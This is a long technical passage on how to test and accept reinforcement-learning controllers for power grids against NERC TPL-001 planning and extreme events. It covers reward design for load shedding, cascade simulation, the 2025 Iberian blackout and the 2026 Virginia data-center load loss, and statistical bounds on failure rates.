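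A newer study, *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to P1. It applied three-phase faults to a 39-bus grid and cleared them by disconnecting a line after 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 seconds. Each of the ten generators had its own learned controller and an energy storage unit that could absorb or supply power. The grid stabilized in all 24 runs, including nine with faults not used in training. Stabilization took 12 seconds on average, compared with 43 seconds under a conventional central controller. A conventional controller using only local measurements failed every time.

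Al-Refai and colleagues do not report runs without a controller, so the results do not show how many of these faults the grid would have survived without one. Their model covers rotor motion but not voltage recovery, and they leave communication delays to future work. The controllers also use the grid's layout after the fault to choose which neighboring generators to monitor, so in service they would first have to identify which line had opened.

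The study's stability test is looser than a planner's damping limit. The grid counts as stable once every generator's speed stays within 1 percent (0.6 Hz) of nominal for 0.2 seconds. A rotor swinging 30 degrees each way once a second would pass even if the swings never died down.

Kwon, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did test delays of up to 0.10 seconds in measurements sent between areas of a 68-bus grid with 16 generators. They also tested lost data packets and, in separate runs, one to three line outages combined with changes in renewable output. Their training method limits how much the results vary as well as the average penalty, which reduced the worst oscillations. With three added converters that could adjust their power output, the damping of the slowest oscillation was 26 percent, compared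 with 14 percent with generators alone and no limit on variation.

The fastest listed oscillation, at 1.45 Hz, had much less damping. The study's damping ratio is rounded to 0.03, but the underlying numbers give 2.6 percent, below the 3 percent that ITC Holdings requires. Kwon and colleagues argue that disturbances barely excite such local oscillations. A planner would have to check this by simulating the faults in Table 1, because the study mainly used random disturbances.

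Some controllers can tolerate longer delays because they address a slower problem. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) reports reliable performance on a 39-bus grid with delays of up to 0.8 seconds. The controller redispatches generation and sheds load in stages to limit a drop in frequency that takes seconds to develop. The same delay would be far too long in the rotor example above.

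Computing time can also limit how a controller is used. *Causality-Aware LLM-Enhanced Graph Representation Learning* (2026) cuts the time needed to compute control actions from more than 35 minutes to 39 seconds. A utility could use that to prepare actions before a fault, but it is too slow for choosing them after one. The study also reports a time of less than 30 milliseconds, but this covers only the neural network's calculation, so testers have to check which of the two times applies.

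### Load-shedding rewards and Table 1

In Huang and colleagues' load-shedding tests, no fault lasted longer than 0.1 seconds, about the normal clearing time. Table 1 generally forbids load shedding in P1, so a planner would conclude from the 462 cases of delayed recovery that the grid needs reinforcement, whereas the controller is trained to respond to them by disconnecting customers.

The reward subtracts points for low voltage and for each megawatt of load shed, with the same weights for every fault. It uses a voltage curve from Exelon's 2009 planning criteria, which requires voltage to recover to 95 percent of nominal within 1.5 seconds. ITC Holdings allows 8 seconds to reach 92 or 93 percent. A controller trained on the faster curve may shed load when the voltage would have recovered by itself within ITC's limit.

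In a simplified version of this reward at one bus, the controller loses points every 0.1 seconds equal to 260 times the voltage shortfall below 0.95, where nominal voltage is 1. It also loses a fixed p points if it sheds 40 MW.

| Event on a 138 kV line | Voltage without shedding | Points lost | Voltage with 40 MW shed | Points lost, before p | Points saved by shedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
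| P1, normal clearing | 0.85 for 5 seconds, then 0.95 | 1,300 | 0.85 for 1 second, then 0.95 | 260 | 1,040 |
| P4, stuck breaker | 0.65 for 0.6 seconds, then 0.95 | 468 | 0.65 for 0.3 seconds, then 0.95 | 234 | 234 |

The P1 event meets ITC Holdings' voltage limits without load shedding, so the controller should leave customers connected, which it will do only if p is above 1,040. The P4 event fails the limits without shedding because the voltage stays below 70 percent for more than half a second. NERC permits shedding at this voltage level, so the controller should shed load, which it will do only if p is below 234. No single value of p gives the right action in both events. Huang and colleagues' weights would put p at about 60, assuming the usual 100 MW unit, so the controller would shed load in both.

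The developer can add a penalty that depends on the category. Let L be the load shed in megawatts and L_k the amount allowed in category k:

r = −260 × (voltage shortfall) − 1.5 × (load shed in this step) − 100 × (increase in max(0, L − L_k) in this step)

L_k is zero wherever Table 1 forbids load shedding. For P4 and P5 events in the HV class, ITC Holdings allows up to 300 MW of load shedding in its Michigan systems and none in its Midwest system. Under the Michigan limit, the penalty for shedding 40 MW is 4,060 points in the P1 event and 60 in the P4 event, so the controller acts correctly in both.

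Even with a penalty, the controller may still shed load if the event is bad enough. If ten buses had the same low voltage in the P1 event, shedding would save 10,400 points, so the controller would shed load despite the 4,060-point penalty. It is safer to have a check outside the controller that blocks load shedding whenever L_k is zero. A controller that calculates its actions by optimization can include the limit directly. For example, *Response-Driven Optimal Emergency Control of Power Systems* uses a neural network to estimate how each action affects stability and then chooses actions by linear programming, so a cap on load shedding could be added as a constraint.

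The controller needs the contingency category. The simulator can supply it during training, but on the real grid P1 and P4 events start identically and differ only when the breaker fails to open, so the controller needs the signal from the breaker-failure relay. P5 is harder because the failed relay may send no signal, in which case the controller has to infer the failure from how long the fault lasts and which remote breakers open. The controller also needs a record of earlier failures to classify a second line loss, because load shedding is allowed if the first loss was another line (P6) but not if it was a generator (P3).

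When the category is unclear, blocking load shedding is the safer default for compliance, although it may worsen the outcome in P5. Testers can check the logic by running the P1 and P4 versions of each fault at the same place. They should then repeat the P4 run without the breaker-failure signal and the P1 run with a false one. Any load the controller sheds in that last run is a P1 failure caused by a single bad signal.

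## Testing extreme events and events the table does not list

The tests so far score the grid against limits in Table 1. Planners must also study extreme events, but Table 1 sets no limits that the grid must meet during them. A tester can instead run the same event several times and compare the outcomes.

### Scoring an event that has no pass mark

Each extreme event needs three runs from the same base case. The first run has the controller in service, along with any automatic schemes and operating procedures the utility will keep. The second is a do-nothing baseline in which only protection operates. The third uses the utility's existing procedures, with operators acting as slowly as they would in a real emergency.

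The tester records the load lost, the number of elements that trip after the initial event, and whether cascading starts. Load lost should be the total, including Consequential Load Loss, because a cascade can black out a city solely through lines that protection opens. Whether an event counts as cascading depends on the planner's own criteria, which might exclude even the 300 MW blackout in the earlier town example.

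The number of trips is the weakest of these measures because it can stay low even when the whole grid fails. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024), an agent trained to minimize cascading failures often allowed one catastrophic failure to bring down the whole grid at once, after which no more lines could trip.

A reasonable rule is that the controller may not make any event worse. Let W_c be the load lost with the controller, W_0 with no action, and W_p with existing procedures. For every event:

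W_c ≤ min(W_0, W_p) + ε

The tolerance ε, perhaps 20 MW, allows for small simulation differences. The controller also fails if cascading starts with it in service but not in the better of the other two runs. Comparing it only with the do-nothing baseline would be too lenient, since operators may already do much better.

The table gives invented results for five extreme events.

| Event | Load lost, no action | Load lost, existing procedures | Load lost, controller | Result |
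|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in a shared corridor | 900 MW | 400 MW | 150 MW | Pass |
| Two lines, no adjustments between losses | 800 MW | 500 MW | 100 MW | Pass |
| Entire substation | 600 MW | 600 MW | 400 MW | Pass |
| All units at a power plant | 300 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW | Pass |
| Tower line with three circuits | 200 MW | 150 MW | 700 MW | Fail |
| Average | 560 MW | 370 MW | 310 MW | |

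The controller fails because of the tower event, even though it loses 16 percent less load on average than existing procedures. Its developer could reasonably object that the rule rejects a controller that would help customers overall.

But the average treats all five events as equally likely. The controller saves 850 MW across the other four events and loses 550 MW in the tower event. If the tower event happens more than about one and a half times as often as each of the others, the controller does more harm than good. Utilities rarely know the frequency of extreme events that precisely, so the average is a poor reason to accept the controller.

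The strict rule also has a drawback, which is that a controller that never acts will pass, while almost any other will make a few events worse on a list of several hundred. Testers should therefore also report the average and investigate each worsened event as a fault. For example, if the controller splits a substation after the tower falls and leaves half the load on one line, the utility can block that action and rerun the whole list, since the block may change other results. Correcting the policy is a stronger remedy, because the controller may make the same mistake in events that nobody simulated.

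### How to simulate a cascade

1. Remove the initial elements and solve the power flow.
2. Open every line loaded beyond its relay setting, and disconnect generators and customers' equipment whose voltage is outside the range that their protection accepts.
3. Find any islands. In each one, shed load or trip generation as the automatic frequency protection would.
4. Solve again. If the controller's next observation is due, let it act. Repeat until nothing more trips.

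This method misses generators that fall out of step and voltages that collapse within seconds. Detecting these failures requires a stability simulation with relay models. Even for slow cascades of overloaded lines, the result can depend on assumptions about when lines trip.

For example, suppose four identical lines carry all of a city's 1,160 MW, and an extreme event removes two of them. The other two then carry 580 MW each, against an emergency rating of 400 MW. A plant in the city, idling near zero output, can add 20 MW a minute. Bringing both lines down to 400 MW takes 360 MW from the plant, which it needs 18 minutes to reach. The controller orders the plant to ramp up at minute 5, and operators would do so at minute 15.

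| Assumption about the two remaining lines | No action | Operators | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays open at 500 MW | Blackout | Blackout | Blackout |
| Relays open at 600 MW, and lines never sag | No load lost | No load lost | No load lost |
| Relays open at 600 MW, and a line sags into a tree after 25 minutes above 400 MW | Blackout | Blackout | No load lost |
| Same, but after 20 minutes | Blackout | Blackout | Blackout |

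The controller appears to help in only one row. In that row, the lines spend 23 minutes above 400 MW, so the benefit disappears if a tree is slightly taller than assumed. Grid2Op's 15-minute cutoff for overloaded lines is a similar assumption.

The order of trips also affects the result. Suppose two overloaded lines are in series on the same path. If the program opens both at once, it counts two trips. If it opens the more overloaded one first, the flow on the other drops to zero and that line stays in service. Testers should run each event with early, expected and late trip settings. If the controller beats the baseline under some settings but not others, the test has not shown which is better.

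### Experiments with severe outages

Peter and Korkali's 2024 study was an early attempt to combine learned controllers with N-k screening. They simulated every combination of one to five line losses on a 14-bus grid with 20 lines, 21,699 combinations in all, after raising the load by 25 percent. The agent had two policies, one for ordinary conditions and one that took over when any line's rho exceeded a threshold. An opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines during the run. Higher scores are better:

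| Initial line losses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 95.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Without the agent | 70.2 | 37.5 | 15.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The agent scored higher with five lines gone, a quarter of the total, than with one line gone, which is implausible for a real grid. In the standard 14-bus grid, only one line connects one of the buses to the rest, and a quarter of all five-line combinations include that line. Grid2Op ends a run when a generator or load is cut off, so a score of 99 is hard to explain unless the agent could quickly reconnect lines. In the published description, the opponent disconnects every line whenever none is heavily loaded. No controller could survive that, so the program must have worked differently. The study is useful mainly for its design, which tests every combination with and without the agent.

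A more recent study, *A cascading policy learning framework for enhancing power grid resilience* (Bensalah, Marir and colleagues, 2025), used random attacks instead of a complete list. It trained one agent with three reinforcement learning algorithms in sequence. "Cascading" refers to this training, and the study does not model relay cascades in detail. The grid, which has 36 substations, and the line-disconnecting opponent both came from the 2020 competition. The reward gave the most weight to the loading the grid would have after losing each line.

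The agent kept the grid running for at least 24 hours in 84 of 100 test scenarios. Agents trained with only one of the algorithms did so in 0, 2 and 34. But with one attack a day, most of these 24-hour runs probably contained a single forced outage, so the result is closer to P1 than to an extreme event. Bensalah and colleagues trained each version once, and for one training order they report 42 percent in a table and 62 percent in a chart. They did not compare the agent with conventional control and acknowledge that they did not systematically test multi-line outages.

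In ten of the 16 failures, the opponent disconnected an important line just before scheduled maintenance took a nearby parallel line out of service. A human operator would normally postpone the maintenance, but the agent could not, so these runs show what happens when two lines are out and the maintenance schedule is fixed. In the other six, the loss of several lines cut off a substation. Topology changes cannot supply customers who have no line left, so a do-nothing run would show whether the agent contributed to those failures.

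Later research does not seem to have filled the gap. Krame Kadurha and colleagues included a few overlapping outages in their 2026 tests but did not score them separately. No published study seems to compare the load lost in each extreme event with and without a learned controller.

### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. The main official accounts are the Spanish government's June 2025 report and the October 2025 factual report by an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Both describe a cascade of overvoltages, in which plants disconnected because the voltage was too high. The panel called the event the first of its kind.

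In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage oscillated across the peninsula. Operators cut exports to France and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected about 355 MW of generation. More plants tripped in other provinces, and in about 20 seconds the grid lost roughly 2,000 MW. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and tripped more plants. The peninsula then fell out of step with the rest of Europe, the lines to France opened, and the grid collapsed.

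The first loss would fit category P1 of NERC's table, although the table does not apply in Europe. A P1 study could have found the cascade if it had started from a similar grid state and included the voltage at which each plant disconnects. The later losses go beyond the loss of two power plants, which the table lists as an extreme event, and would fall under "other events based upon operating experience".

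A planning study could miss this cascade for two reasons. First, TPL-001-5.1 explicitly tells planners to simulate generators tripping when their voltage is too low, but it does not mention high voltage. A general clause covers everything that protection would disconnect, but a tester who programs only the named trips would see no cascade. Second, the standard requires an off-peak case, but planners could choose an autumn night, when many conventional plants are controlling voltage, instead of a sunny spring midday, when few are.

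A topology agent tested on the table's contingencies would probably not have been prepared for this event. It monitors line loading, which was not the problem, and Grid2Op controls voltage automatically. A common hand-written rule that reconnects any open line could have raised the voltage further. An agent trained to shed load when voltage is low would not have helped either, because disconnecting customers raises the voltage.

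A learned voltage controller is the strongest candidate if it was trained on cases with high voltages and few plants able to absorb reactive power. But the Spanish government's report found that several conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, so a simulator in which every plant responds fully would overstate what the controller could have done. The tester can repeat the event with some plants delivering only half the response the controller orders.

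### The loss of data center load in Virginia

On July 22, 2026, part of a conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230 kV line in the area of Dominion, a Virginia utility, and caused a short circuit between two phases. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of Dominion and the grid operator PJM. Relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles, at most 0.05 seconds, and no breaker stuck. The breakers then reclosed automatically, once almost immediately and four more times over the next 81 seconds, and opened again each time because the fault was still there.

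Nearby data centers switched to their own backup power, initially removing 2,970 MW of load from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The preliminary net loss was about 3,800 MW, which raised the frequency to 60.092 Hz. Capacitor banks tripped on high voltage, operators switched in reactors, and PJM lowered generation and recovered its balance within nine minutes. The customers returned to the grid within half an hour, and no cascade followed.

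The fault itself belongs in P1. A three-phase fault with normal clearing, which P1 requires, is harsher than a two-phase fault. But an ordinary P1 simulation might not have reproduced the event. TPL-001-5.1 requires planners to simulate reclosing within one second, not repeated attempts over more than a minute. Some data centers have backup systems that count voltage dips and disconnect them from the grid after several in a short time, so a simulation with one or two dips might show them staying connected. The standard requires load models that consider the behavior of motors, but it does not mention data centers.

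Even a simulation that included the load loss might have counted the event as a pass. NERC's glossary excludes load that customers' own equipment disconnects from Non-Consequential Load Loss. Line flows near the data centers would mostly fall, so a controller judged by rho would score very well. Keeping voltage-sensitive load connected, as advised earlier, also hides the problem because the simulation then omits the high voltage that follows the loss. Testers need to run the simulation both with that load connected and with it disconnecting.

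The extreme event closest to the July loss is "Loss of a large Load or major Load center". Dominion's Loudoun County group of data centers can draw up to 4,248 MW, so a planner who removed all of it would have covered the size of that loss. The table lists this event only among the steady-state events, which omit the two waves and the voltage rise between them.

The controllers from the experiments described earlier would have faced conditions they had not met in training. An agent trained in Grid2Op has never had to act after a load disconnects. A voltage controller that had learned to switch in capacitors after a dip could have raised the voltage just before the second wave. A load-shedding controller that reacted to the repeated dips would have added to the generation surplus.

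### Adding events from experience

The table allows planners to add both events. Its steady-state and stability lists each end with an entry for other events drawn from operating experience, and NERC does not restrict this to experience on the planner's own grid. An American planner could therefore add the overvoltage cascade from Spain.

Large losses of data center load had occurred well before July 2026. PJM lists losses of about 1,500 MW each in July 2024 and February 2025. Savalia's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) describes the 2024 event as six faults in 82 seconds, all cleared properly. NERC's *Incident Review* of that event recorded a frequency of 60.047 Hz and a voltage 7 percent above nominal. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) dates the review to January 2025, so planners had at least 18 months to add such an event before July 2026. Henry's *Large Load Risk* notes a second NERC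 review of similar losses in Texas.

Adding the sudden loss of data center load to the test suite requires data that planners may not have, because data centers were not subject to NERC's standards. Draft standard CLO-001 would require modeling data on how data centers trip and ride through disturbances, according to Henry. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM expects minimum ride-through requirements only in 2027. Until data center owners supply their settings, testers have to assume how much load will disconnect.

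An added extreme event also has no performance requirement, so a planner who found that it caused cascading could leave the grid unchanged. A utility testing a controller can be stricter and can add events to its own acceptance test without waiting for NERC. It then has to run the new events on any controller version already in service.

Past load losses are a poor guide to how large the next one will be. A tester who added the 2024 loss at 1,500 MW would have tested less than half of what disconnected in 2026. For each fault near a large group of data centers, the tester can increase the lost load in steps of 500 MW, up to the group's full load, with and without the controller. The tester should record the highest voltage and frequency in each run, and simulate a second wave of disconnections whenever the voltage exceeds the assumed trip setting. If the grid withstands a loss of 4,000 MW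 without the controller but only 3,000 MW with it, the controller has made the grid less secure against this event, and none of the planning events would reveal this.

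## Deciding whether the controller passes and what a pass shows

These tests produce thousands of results, and some will conflict. A controller may shed less load than operators would in a P7 event, make one extreme event worse, and leave a line at 101 percent of its rating in a minor P1 event. The utility should write the rule for weighing these results before the first run, because afterwards it could easily fit the rule to a controller it already wants.

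### The acceptance rule

Each simulated event has its own requirement, and a good average cannot make up for a failure.

| Events | Limits | Load shedding by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal ratings and voltage limits | None |
| P1, P3, line opening in P2 | All steady-state and stability limits | None, except at places and in amounts already approved under footnote 12 |
| Other P2 events, P4 and P5, if EHV and not involving a bus-tie breaker | All limits | None |
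| The same events if HV, all bus-tie events, P6, P7 | All limits | Allowed (in P6 only after the second loss), up to what operators would shed to meet the same limits |
| Extreme events | No more load lost than in the better of the do-nothing run and the run with existing procedures, and no new cascading | Counts as load lost |
| Any planning event combined with a failure of the controller | Those of the original event | As in the original event |

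The cap on shedding in the fourth row goes beyond Table 1.

If the grid passes a planning event without the controller and fails it with the controller, the utility should reject that version. If the grid fails either way, the failure counts against the controller only when a Corrective Action Plan relies on the controller to prevent it. The utility can also accept a controller for a narrower role, such as an adviser or with fewer permitted actions, but must then repeat the tests under those restrictions.

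### Who decides, and on what evidence

NERC and its regional entities audit planners for compliance with TPL-001, but they do not approve controllers under it. If the controller counts as a Remedial Action Scheme, the Reliability Coordinator has to approve it. Otherwise, the utility decides.

NERC already requires each Planning Coordinator to agree with its Transmission Planners on who performs which studies, and the same agreement could cover controller tests. The Transmission Planner could run the tests, while the Planning Coordinator keeps some cases hidden from the developer and reviews the results. The operators who will work with the controller should be able to refuse it. The developer can explain failures but should not choose the cases or score the results.

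State regulators may also ask for the results. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and warned that a "growing dependency" on it carried risk.

The file should identify the exact version of everything tested, including the neural network, activation threshold, hand-written rules and any simulator the controller uses to choose actions. It should list the base cases, the contingencies with their causes, the ratings and voltage limits, and the reason for leaving out any event. For each event, it should include the results with the controller, with no action and with existing procedures, plus a log of the controller's actions. It should also record every unsolved power flow and how many earlier versions failed.

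Planners must send their annual assessment to neighboring planners within 90 days of completing it and answer documented comments within another 90. A utility could do the same with the controller's test results, since the controller's switching may increase the load on a neighbor's lines. NERC requires planners to keep evidence for three calendar years, which is too short for a controller. The utility should keep the file on each version for as long as that version is in service, and longer if an incident might be traced to it.

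### A pass on a grid that was already secure

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 planning events on a grid that already complies with TPL-001, and the controller passes them all but acts in only 60. In the other 1,940, the result is the same as if the utility had never installed it. Those 60 passes show that the controller did no harm in those cases, but they show a benefit only where the grid would have failed without it.

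To find out whether the controller helps, the tester has to stress the grid until the baseline fails. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) gave three public test grids line ratings that made them N-1 secure at nominal load, with some margin, and then scaled the load. In the resulting cases, 4, 34 and 63 percent of single line outages caused an overload.

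In the three-line example, the city plant has 80 MW of spare capacity and can raise its output by 4 MW a minute. One line fails, and each of the other two must be back at 280 MW within 30 minutes. The controller gives its order at minute 5 and operators give theirs at minute 18.

| Transfer | No action | Operators | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 MW | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 580 MW | Fail | Pass | Pass |
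| 630 MW | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 660 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

At 540 MW, nothing needs fixing. At 580 MW, the controller beats the do-nothing baseline, but operators would also have handled the case, so the utility gains little. The controller outperforms operators only between 608 and 640 MW, where it saves a case they would lose. Above 640 MW, the remaining lines exceed their emergency rating immediately, and no redispatch is fast enough.

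The most useful stressed cases are therefore those in which existing procedures fail but an optimal power flow shows that a pass is still possible. NERC's sensitivity cases are a natural starting point for finding them. The tester can report the highest transfer at which the system survives each outage under each of the three arrangements (560, 608 and 640 MW here), which gives a planner more information than a pass rate.

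### How many runs without a failure

The planning events can be run in full on a handful of base cases, but nobody can run every state the grid might enter. For those states the tester has to sample. Suppose the controller fails in a fraction p of cases and the tester draws n cases independently. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

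p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures, 300 trials bound the failure rate at 1 percent, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials.

The failure-rate bound a utility needs depends on how often the controller has to act. If the grid has 100 line outages a year, a controller that fails 1 percent of the time mishandles about one outage a year, and one that fails 1 time in 10,000 mishandles about one a century. A preventive agent that makes a choice every five minutes makes 105,120 choices a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about ten wrong choices a year.

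Computing 30,000 steady-state runs takes little time, but runs on one grid are not independent trials, because they share the same lines, weak spots and controller. Two outages in the same hour start from the same flows, and each hour is usually much like the one before, so failures come in clusters. In the 2020 tests by Omnes and colleagues, every agent's N-1 score tended to fall when load was high and recover when it was low.

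Suppose the tester picks 100 archived states and runs 300 outages on each, 30,000 runs in all. A rough correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per state and r is the correlation between results in the same state. If r is 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 970 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01 to 0.3 percent. If every run passes, the tester can't estimate r from the pass-or-fail results and has to use something that still varies, such as each run's margin to the nearest limit.

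If the tester draws 30,000 combinations independently at random from the 1.6 million combinations of hourly state and line outage counted earlier and finds no failure, then at most 1 in 10,000 of the 1.6 million would fail, at 95 percent confidence. The random draw makes this valid however similar the hours are. But the result applies only to last year's archive, and the utility will run the controller next year. For estimating next year's failure rate, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of separate weather and load situations in the archive, which is probably no more than one a day. A year without a failure then gives an upper bound of 3/365, or 0.8 percent, and reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 days, or 82 years. Artificial states can supply more trials, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of states that the generating program produces.

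### A guarantee for one moment at a time

A controller also moves the grid into states that past operators rarely produced, so a safety estimate from past data may no longer hold. Researchers call this change in conditions deployment shift.

Manoharan's method, published in July 2026, draws a new random sample of outages each time the controller chooses an operating point. It uses a quick linear estimate to give each single-line outage a danger score, then runs a full power flow for each outage in the sample. From these results it finds the highest score below which it can safely skip the remaining outages, and it runs full power flows for those above that score.

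The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the outages below the cutoff would overload a line. It holds separately at every operating point, for any controller, and even if the quick estimate is poor, though the program then has to run more power flows. It assumes that the random sample does not depend on which outages cause overloads and that the full power flow is correct. The guarantee covers line loading but not voltage, and the tests leave out outages that cut off part of the grid.

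To test the method under distribution shift, Manoharan replaced a simple proportional dispatch on a 300-bus grid with one that minimizes cost and ignores outages. The share of outages causing an overload rose from 30 to 61 percent. With a cutoff calibrated on the old dispatch, 16.6 percent of the skipped outages caused violations, above the 15 percent limit. The new method reduced this to 4.3 percent but had to run 84 percent of all the power flows.

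The standard setting was the 15 percent limit with 90 percent confidence. That would be a strange pass mark for P1, because if the program treated 200 outages as safe to skip, 30 of them could overload a line without breaking the guarantee. The actual rates on the three test grids were much lower, between 0.3 and 1.2 percent at single operating points, but those lower rates aren't guaranteed. A stricter limit needs a larger sample, for the same reason as the 3/n rule, and at 1 percent the program had to check every outage on the two smaller grids. Manoharan presents the method as a screen and says it should not replace a full check where policy requires one.

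The study did not test a trained controller. The method also examines the grid as the controller leaves it before an outage, so it does not test what the controller does afterward. It is probably best used to check a preventive agent in service, after the agent has passed the planning events.

### Training on the test

Anyone can read Table 1, and a developer with a model of the grid can generate most of the contingency list from it. The developer can therefore train a controller on events that will appear in the test.

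Training on the tested outages is mostly harmless for single outages. The list of single line losses is complete until someone builds a new line, so a developer who leaves some of them out of training deprives the controller of useful practice. Training becomes a problem when the controller learns the right response to an outage in one base case but responds wrongly when the load is 5 percent higher. TPL-001 requires so few base cases that a large neural network could memorize the right responses to them.

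The tester should therefore hold out mainly grid states. These should be whole seasons or a full year rather than random hours, because the hours just before and after a random hour will be in the training data. The tester should also hold out some maintenance outages and some of the 34,410 ordered pairs of line losses. Holding out a few single outages also helps show how the controller copes with something unfamiliar, but if the developer retrains on those outages before delivery, the delivered version is untested.

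A hidden case is only good for one attempt, because once the developer learns why a version failed, the case becomes training material. Repeated attempts also produce passes by luck. If every version a developer submits has a true failure rate of 1 percent, each has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. If the developer submits 20 versions and the tester draws new cases for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 percent. To keep that overall risk at 5 percent, the tester has to limit each version's chance of passing by luck to about 0.25 percent, which takes about 600 trials per version. The tester should therefore agree on the number of attempts in advance.

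Hidden cases have limits that adding more cases will not fix. They come from the same grid model as the training data, so they share that model's errors. They also reflect the same people's ideas of what can go wrong, so a tester who had never thought of data centers disconnecting after repeated voltage dips would have left that event out of both sets.

### Events without probabilities

Table 1 does not state how often any event happens, so a list of passes contains no estimate of risk. A controller that fails one of 2,000 events could be failing one that happens every summer or one that happens every 500 years. NERC asks for a frequency mainly in the footnote 12 procedure, along with the number of hours a year when load is high enough to require shedding.

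Researchers have long criticized the deterministic approach. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) notes that this approach treats every scenario as equally risky. *A Comprehensive Review on Power System Risk-Based Transient Stability* (2022) adds that a "stable" or "unstable" result cannot measure risk.

A probabilistic criterion weights each outcome by its chance. Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2016), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, proposed one that suits controllers unusually well, because it includes the chance that the corrective action fails. Let π_c be the probability of contingency c, π_b the probability that the corrective action turns out in way b, and s the resulting cost to customers. The expected cost is

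Σ_c π_c Σ_b π_b s(c, b)

The operator minimizes this together with the cost of running the grid. To limit disasters, the probability that s stays below a set maximum must be at least 1 − ε. In the simplified version, the corrective action either works or does nothing. For a learned controller, the model must also allow for the action making things worse.

The formula connects the number of test runs to money. In the three-line example, the utility could let 640 MW flow and rely on the controller, or limit the transfer to 608 MW, which operators can handle without it. If this choice arises in 500 hours a year and replacing the 32 MW with local generation costs an extra $25 per MWh, the lower limit costs $400,000 a year. Suppose also that a line fails during those hours once every two years, that a controller failure then blacks out 640 MW for eight hours, and that each lost MWh costs customers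 $20,000.

| Failure rate of the controller | Expected cost of blackouts per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent (the bound from 300 passes) | $512,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the bound from 30,000 passes) | $5,120 |

After 300 passes, the utility cannot rule out that relying on the controller costs more than it saves. After 30,000 passes, the controller is clearly cheaper on these numbers, if the trials were independent and the utility accepts the small chance of a blackout.

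Planners have mostly not adopted such criteria. Karangelos and colleagues list poor data, heavy computation, disputes over who pays, and the difficulty of measuring the benefit as obstacles. The 2019 paper adds that operators find probabilistic criteria complex and are satisfied with their current results. *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion* (2026) reports that planning models still usually apply N-1 through fixed lists of contingencies.

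Some probabilistic versions are also weaker than they sound. *Chance-Constrained Outage Scheduling using a Machine Learning Proxy* (2018) measures reliability as the share of single outages that the grid survives, and requires that share to stay above a minimum with a stated probability. But it counts an outage as survived if the power flow has a solution, even if the outage overloads a line.

Rough probabilities may still be useful. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) compared planning methods for cases where it is uncertain which data centers will be built. Planning with probabilities balanced cost and reliability well even when the estimates were wrong across a broad range. Those estimates were for construction projects, and the result may not hold for outages, particularly rare ones.

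The sensible course for a learned controller is to keep the strict rule and add a risk estimate. The utility can take outage rates for lines and generators from its own records, but rates for stuck breakers and hidden relay failures will be much less certain, so the estimate should be a range. The utility should not use an expected value to excuse a P1 failure, because the failure rates behind it are the least certain numbers in the calculation.

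### How long a pass lasts

Planners may normally reuse a study for up to five years, but only if the system has not materially changed. They must document how they decide which changes are material. For an ordinary grid, a new 345 kV line is clearly a material change, but replacing a transformer with one of the same size usually isn't.

Every retraining should count as a material change, because a study of a grid with an automatic controller also models the controller. Even a small update should count, since a slight change in weights can flip the choice between two actions that scored almost equally. Retesting after every update could prevent frequent improvement and leave known errors in service for longer, but a faster retest can avoid most of this problem.

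If the tester has saved every observation and action from the old version's runs, they can feed the new version the same observations without simulating the grid. If it picks the same action at every step of a run, the result of that run cannot change, and the tester can keep it. Only runs with a different action need a new simulation, starting from the first difference. If the new version differs in 3 percent of a million runs, the tester simulates 30,000. This works for the fixed list, but the hidden cases still have to be new because the developer may have trained on the old ones.

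Other changes can alter the controller's behavior without any retraining, such as a different activation threshold, a new permitted action, an update to the simulator it uses to choose actions, or a new input measurement. The utility needs to write down a list of these changes. NERC's draft rules for data centers, which Henry describes, are a possible model. Each Planning Coordinator would have to define and publish what counts as a "qualified change", and a data center planning one would have to go through new studies. A coordinator could publish a similar definition for learned controllers and list any new weights first.

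According to Coyne, if the controller counts as a Remedial Action Scheme, approval of a functionally modified version starts a new period of five full calendar years for its first evaluation. Retraining the controller every year could therefore keep postponing that evaluation, so the utility should count the five years from the first approval.

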